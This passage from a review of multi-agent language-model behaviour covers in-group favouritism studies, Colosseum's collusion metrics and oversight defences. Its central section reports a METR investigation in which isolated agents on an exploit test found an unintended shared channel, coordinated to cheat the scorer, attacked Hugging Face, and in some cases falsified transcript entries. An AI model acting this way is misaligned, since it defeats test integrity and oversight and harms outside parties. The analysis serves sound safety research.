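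A second objection is that language models are trained on text about Tajfel's experiments, so an agent that favours its group may be repeating a well-known finding. Barrie and Törnberg, also cited by Chen, argue that researchers cannot distinguish this leakage from training data from behaviour that emerges among the agents.

Chen answers with the reversed script, in which agents watched their own group favour the other group and then did the same. This is a good answer to the claim that the agents merely repeat Tajfel's finding, since they would then have favoured their own group. It doesn't rule out a broader influence of training data, which is also full of people following the customs of those around them. Language models are also generally good at continuing patterns in their prompts. Chen claims only that the agents conform, not that they have a social identity.

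The objections do not apply equally to the other studies. Wang and colleagues' experiment is the most vulnerable to the second objection because it closely follows Tajfel's design, including its tables of points. Lei and colleagues' questions look less like a famous experiment. Hiding the personas shows that the persona text causes the preference, but not whether agents read that text as a sign of group membership or of expertise.

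## Coalitions that no one designed and ways to limit them

In the experiments above, researchers gave language-model agents group labels or asked them to form groups. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI formed groups even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs the incident from the agents' messages and written reasoning.

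### How isolated agents formed groups

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each must break into a target program through one specified weakness. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel. Some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for each other through a software service they all used. One agent started the main message board late on 8 July to ask for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

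The agents grouped themselves by reading and writing text, without a learned assignment module like SCoUT's. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran the same unreleased research model, so they differed mainly in their tasks, how much longer they could run and what they had already read.

| Group | Members | Reason for working together |
|---|---|---|
| Task team | Agents with exactly the same task | One answer would serve them all |
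| Workstream | Dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks | A general way to fool the automated scorer would help everyone |
| Lane | Agents doing one part of the attack | Coordinators divided up the work |

The agent that started the board took the name PHASEONE10841 from its task. Ten hours later, an agent with the same task but a much larger budget arrived, and the founder sent it a dossier of findings. METR calls the second agent PHASEONE[big], with part of its name redacted. PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Its share of all assignments fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent on 11 July, as other coordinators took over.

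Some agents acted as recruiters. They looked for agents near the end of their runs and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would inform the others. Self-interest doesn't easily explain why those agents agreed. In Guo and colleagues' coalition game, an agent should leave any group that gives it less than it would get alone. But several of the volunteers believed their own tasks were already lost, so they had less to sacrifice.

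The agents also developed rules for sharing work, with words such as HOLD, VETO and "owner". In one team, only one agent was supposed to write to a shared file. When that agent went silent, a teammate looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and took over only when nobody objected. The rules worked less well when another agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then went ahead.

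### Why so many joined the attack

The agents believed that the scorer would read their records to check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. They hoped to learn more about the scorer from data on Hugging Face. METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wrote about helping their peers.

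These figures suggest that a common interest drew in more agents than orders or loyalty did. The board was therefore closer to a coalition, meaning agents whose interests align, than anything SCoUT, LDSA or GRDC produces. But the common interest rested partly on a mistake, because OpenAI ran no such check on the agents' records, and they could have passed with answers they had already got by cheating.

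Once one agent had shown that part of the attack worked, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. METR found one agent that refused to take part. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

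### Limits of the investigation

Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, agreed the questions with them, and could redact non-public information from their report. The investigation's scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour, and the investigators could not run new tests on the main model. They estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, all apparently as small tests.

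The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read most of the material. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was describing, so the number of messages is more reliable than the account of why agents acted as they did.

### How Colosseum defines and measures collusion

METR had to work out after the event what the agents were trying to do. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, test language-model teams on tasks where the intended objective is known exactly. Each agent makes a choice, such as which software ticket to take, and the team's reward F is the sum of its members' rewards. Let x* be the choices the team would make in normal operation. A coalition S of two or more agents is Δ-collusive if its choices lower the reward by at least Δ:

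F(x*) − F(choices of S, choices of the others) ≥ Δ

If a team normally earns 100 but earns 88 when two members coordinate, the loss is 12. The pair counts as collusive if Δ is set at 10, but not at 15. The formula would also count two agents as collusive if they made an honest mistake. Nakamura and colleagues' verbal definition is narrower, because it requires the coalition to coordinate to steer the system away from its objective. They therefore also have a language model read the agents' messages and rate the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

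A separate measure, the coalition advantage, shows who benefits. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the outsiders minus that of the members. If two members have regrets of 1 and 3, and four outsiders have regrets of 4, 5, 6 and 9, the advantage is 6 − 2 = 4.

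Agents can also pursue a mixture of goals, which Nakamura and colleagues write as (1 − λ) × the team's objective + λ × the coalition's objective. Suppose one option is worth 10 to the team and 2 to the coalition, while another is worth 7 and 6. An agent with a λ of 0.2 scores them at 8.4 and 6.8 and picks the first. With a λ of 0.5, it scores them at 6 and 6.5 and picks the second. The agents never calculate λ, which is only an auditor's description of how far their behaviour departs from the team's objective.

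### Whose objective suffers

Coordination, favouritism and collusion can look alike in a message log. The difference lies in who loses by them.

| | Outsiders | The system's intended objective |
|---|---|---|
| Useful coordination | Lose nothing | Gains, or stays the same |
| Favouritism | Lose out to group members | May stay the same |
| Collusion | May lose | Suffers |

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an example of useful coordination. According to *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the study, 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in open-source software, while agents working separately found 21. The coordinated agents also generated about four times as much text and searched more code. On the same code, the two methods cost about the same per flaw but found mostly different flaws.

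Chen's agents showed favouritism when they gave more points to their own group, since the total to be divided was fixed. The OpenAI agents colluded, because the test was supposed to measure what each could do alone. By that standard, even task teams that looked for honest solutions were working against the objective. The incident also harmed Hugging Face, which was not part of the system. Colosseum's formula would not count such harm unless the designer had included it in F.

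### What a private channel changed

Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen members of a team a private channel, with no hint that they should collude. Using 19 models, they compared these teams with teams that had only a public channel. In a further condition, they told the pair to maximise its own joint reward.

| Compared with no private channel | No instruction to collude | Told to favour the pair |
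|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by 1 or more | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The 11 models in the first column are weak evidence of collusion. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to move up or down, 11 or more of the 19 would move up about one time in three. Paired tests across all 19 models also showed no reliable gain in coalition advantage. The average change was 0.31 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19). A longer test of GPT-4.1 mini showed a gain, but Nakamura and colleagues chose that model because it had already shown a large effect.

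The collusion rating did rise reliably, by an average of 0.51 points, but on one version of the scale a rating of 2 still means coordination that could be normal. In Nakamura and colleagues' example of messages from an uninstructed pair, one agent claims a task that suits it and urges its partner to choose another so that they avoid duplicates. This is useful if the rest of the team loses nothing. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that the private channel gave the pair more room to communicate, so the test cannot isolate the effect of secrecy.

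A coalition's success also depended on its members' powers. In a simulated hospital system, coalitions told to favour themselves succeeded more reliably when they included the agent that distributed supplies. Some coalitions gained while the system's total reward stayed close to normal, so an overseer who watched only the total would have missed them.

### Approving agents one at a time

Developers usually test a model before they deploy copies of it, but a team of copies may behave differently from any one of them. Anthropic compared single agents with "AI organisations", teams of agents with a common goal, and found that the teams' solutions were more effective but less ethical. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong et al., 2025) makes the same argument but reports no experiments of its own.

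The OpenAI incident supports only part of this argument. Many of the agents were already trying to cheat before they found the board, so testing agents singly could have revealed that tendency, but not that some would recruit others or give up their own tasks for them. Such a test would also have underestimated what the agents could do, because together they reached milestones that, in METR's judgment, even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

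In a clearer example from Chen's results, GPT-6 Astra divided points fairly among copies of itself but took sides after reading a record of other agents taking sides. An approval test would detect this only if it included such a record.

### Spread responsibility

In a group, each agent can treat a decision as someone else's. Several of the OpenAI agents took the lack of a HOLD or veto as permission to continue. One coordinator's assignments also passed through several agents, so the last one might not know why it was doing the work.

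From the board's records, METR could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, and identified eleven main coordinators of the attack. All eleven had stopped running by early on 12 July, and activity then fell. But many ordinary members stopped at the same time, so it is unclear how much an overseer could limit such a group by stopping its coordinators. Earlier, other agents had taken over as PHASEONE[big] sent fewer assignments.

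Shared decisions can also restrain a group. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would be manipulative. It asked the board for consent or a veto, and ethical objections stopped the plan.

Responsibility can be unclear even when nobody misbehaves. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users either one shared agent or one agent each for tasks such as spending a common budget. Group outcomes were worse with separate agents in all four settings. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

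### One bad convention, many agents

The mistaken belief about the scorer is the clearest example of a group-wide error, because hundreds of agents based their work on it for days. Hu and colleagues describe how this can happen when agents accept and repeat one another's false statements.

But copies of one model can also make the same mistake independently. The OpenAI agents had a common source for their belief, a published paper about ExploitGym. They also invented personal mailboxes on the board at least twice, apparently without copying, before other agents picked up the idea. So the number of agents that share a convention doesn't show how far it has spread through messages.

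Groups can also correct errors. When one agent wrongly predicted the time of the next system reset, others soon showed it was wrong. In Colosseum's meeting-scheduling task, belief in a false claim generally grew as more agents repeated it, but the team's total reward often changed less. When each dishonest agent spread a different claim, belief often stayed low in networks where agents could easily check with others.

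### The case for explicit groups

Overseers can more easily inspect a group if it has a name, a list of members and a stated purpose. GoAgent's groups come with written descriptions, but overseers would have to infer SCoUT's groups from behaviour. METR could reconstruct the OpenAI groups largely because the agents used names and wrote down their assignments.

Large teams can also work openly. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using a shared database, under several layers of safety controls. That team was almost as large as the one on OpenAI's message board, but its designers provided its communication channel. An approved channel may reduce the need for a hidden one, but this example doesn't test that.

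An explicit list of groups can still be wrong about which agents work together. More than half of the messages in SCoUT's tests went outside the sender's group. The list is therefore most useful as a prediction that an overseer can check against the agents' messages and actions.

### Auditing messages and checking claims

Nakamura and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, a language model read the private messages of two agents that were instructed to collude, and used the public channel to report any coalition. Over 40 pairs of runs, this cut the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is 0.71 to 6.06, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

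The audit could also discourage useful coordination, because the monitor is instructed to flag any private agreement about who will do which task, even if it harms no one. Nakamura and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for honest teams. The monitor also has to know which channels to check, and the OpenAI agents used several that nobody had meant to provide.

The other defence gave every agent a reliable record of a colleague's availability while dishonest agents spread false claims about it. Agents believed the claims in none of the cases, down from 8 in 40. This works well for calendars, but many claims have no trusted record to check against.

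### Fixed assignments and logs

A designer can fix the groups in advance, which makes their membership predictable but stops agents from regrouping when their situation changes. It also doesn't prevent unplanned groups from forming. OpenAI's agents effectively had a fixed assignment to work alone.

Logging keeps a record of groups while still letting them change. For SCoUT's largest Pursuit game, a full log of group weights would contain only 100,000 numbers (100 agents × 20 groups × 50 regroupings), but the grouping module would have to keep running after training. For language-model agents, reading the log costs more than keeping it. METR's analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

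A fixed leader can help agents that serve different users. In Paliskara and colleagues' tests, a designated leader and clear priorities improved results when agents shared a budget. But a leader would also be a valuable coalition partner, as the supply agent was in Colosseum's hospitals, so leaders need closer monitoring than other agents.

### Limits on size, lifetime and membership

Neither METR nor Nakamura and colleagues tested limits on group size. A limit could have kept the OpenAI agents from pooling the work of hundreds, but Colosseum's coalitions often had only two members. A limit could also block useful work, such as the four-agent captures in Pursuit.

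Limiting how long a group lasts may achieve little if its knowledge survives. PHASEONE10841 passed its findings to a successor before its own run ended. OpenAI had also erased an earlier message board when it replaced the shared service on 6 July, but agents in the new runs were exchanging messages again within about 20 hours. A useful limit would have to cover shared files and channels as well as agents, but honest teams would then lose their notes too.

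Reshuffling members could weaken loyalties based on shared history, which had strong effects in Chen's experiments. But it could also spread bad habits. Suppose 100 agents work in ten groups of ten, and all the agents in one group have learned to cheat. After one random reshuffle, about seven of the ten new groups would contain at least one cheating agent. Frequent changes can also damage performance, as LDSA's poor results with random subtasks suggest, although those agents were small trained networks.

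### Restricted channels and shared rewards

Closing communication channels limits what agents can plan together, but they may not need to talk to coordinate. 冷眸 reports that agents in Anthropic's study colluded on prices through public signals, without direct communication. Restrictions can also remove the links that agents use to check false claims. One compromise is to allow communication only through channels that overseers can read, and to add independent checks on agents that control important resources.

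Rewarding the whole population instead of each group removes one incentive to collude. Suppose an action gives each of a group's ten members 1 point but takes 0.2 points from each of the other 90 agents. The group gains 10 points and the others lose 18, so a group reward encourages the action and a population reward discourages it. However, like any team-wide reward, a population reward makes the training signal noisier.

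A population reward that counted only passed tests would not have prevented the OpenAI incident. The agents were already looking for a cheat that would help everyone on the board, and such a reward would have favoured it. The reward would also have to count harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

### Contracts between components

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) specifies what each part of a team must deliver instead of who must belong to it. A contract names a subtask, the events the agent must track, a time limit, a required probability of success and a rule for what happens next. Any agent that meets the contract can replace another without changes to the rest of the team.

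Multiplying the success probabilities required of each step gives a minimum for the whole task. If a task has five steps in sequence and each succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time (0.98⁵). Raising the requirement for each step to 99 per cent raises the minimum for the task to 95 per cent. Klukas and Neary estimate the step probabilities from test runs, so these minimums are not strict guarantees.

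In one maze, agents that move like a chess king, knight and rook must press plates to open gates. The king succeeded at its first plate only 1 per cent of the time, so the method switched to another route and later assigned some of the king's steps to the knight. In three other grid-world games, agents trained with the method completed the task in every final test across five training runs, while competing methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train.

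To use these contracts, the designer must describe the whole task as a sequence of events, and idle agents must not interfere with the others. Only one subtask can run at a time, which made some games longer. Klukas and Neary did not test for collusion, and their contracts don't cover side agreements, so two agents could meet their contracts while coordinating on something else. To limit that, a contract would also have to specify which channels and resources each agent may use, and something outside the agents would have to enforce it.
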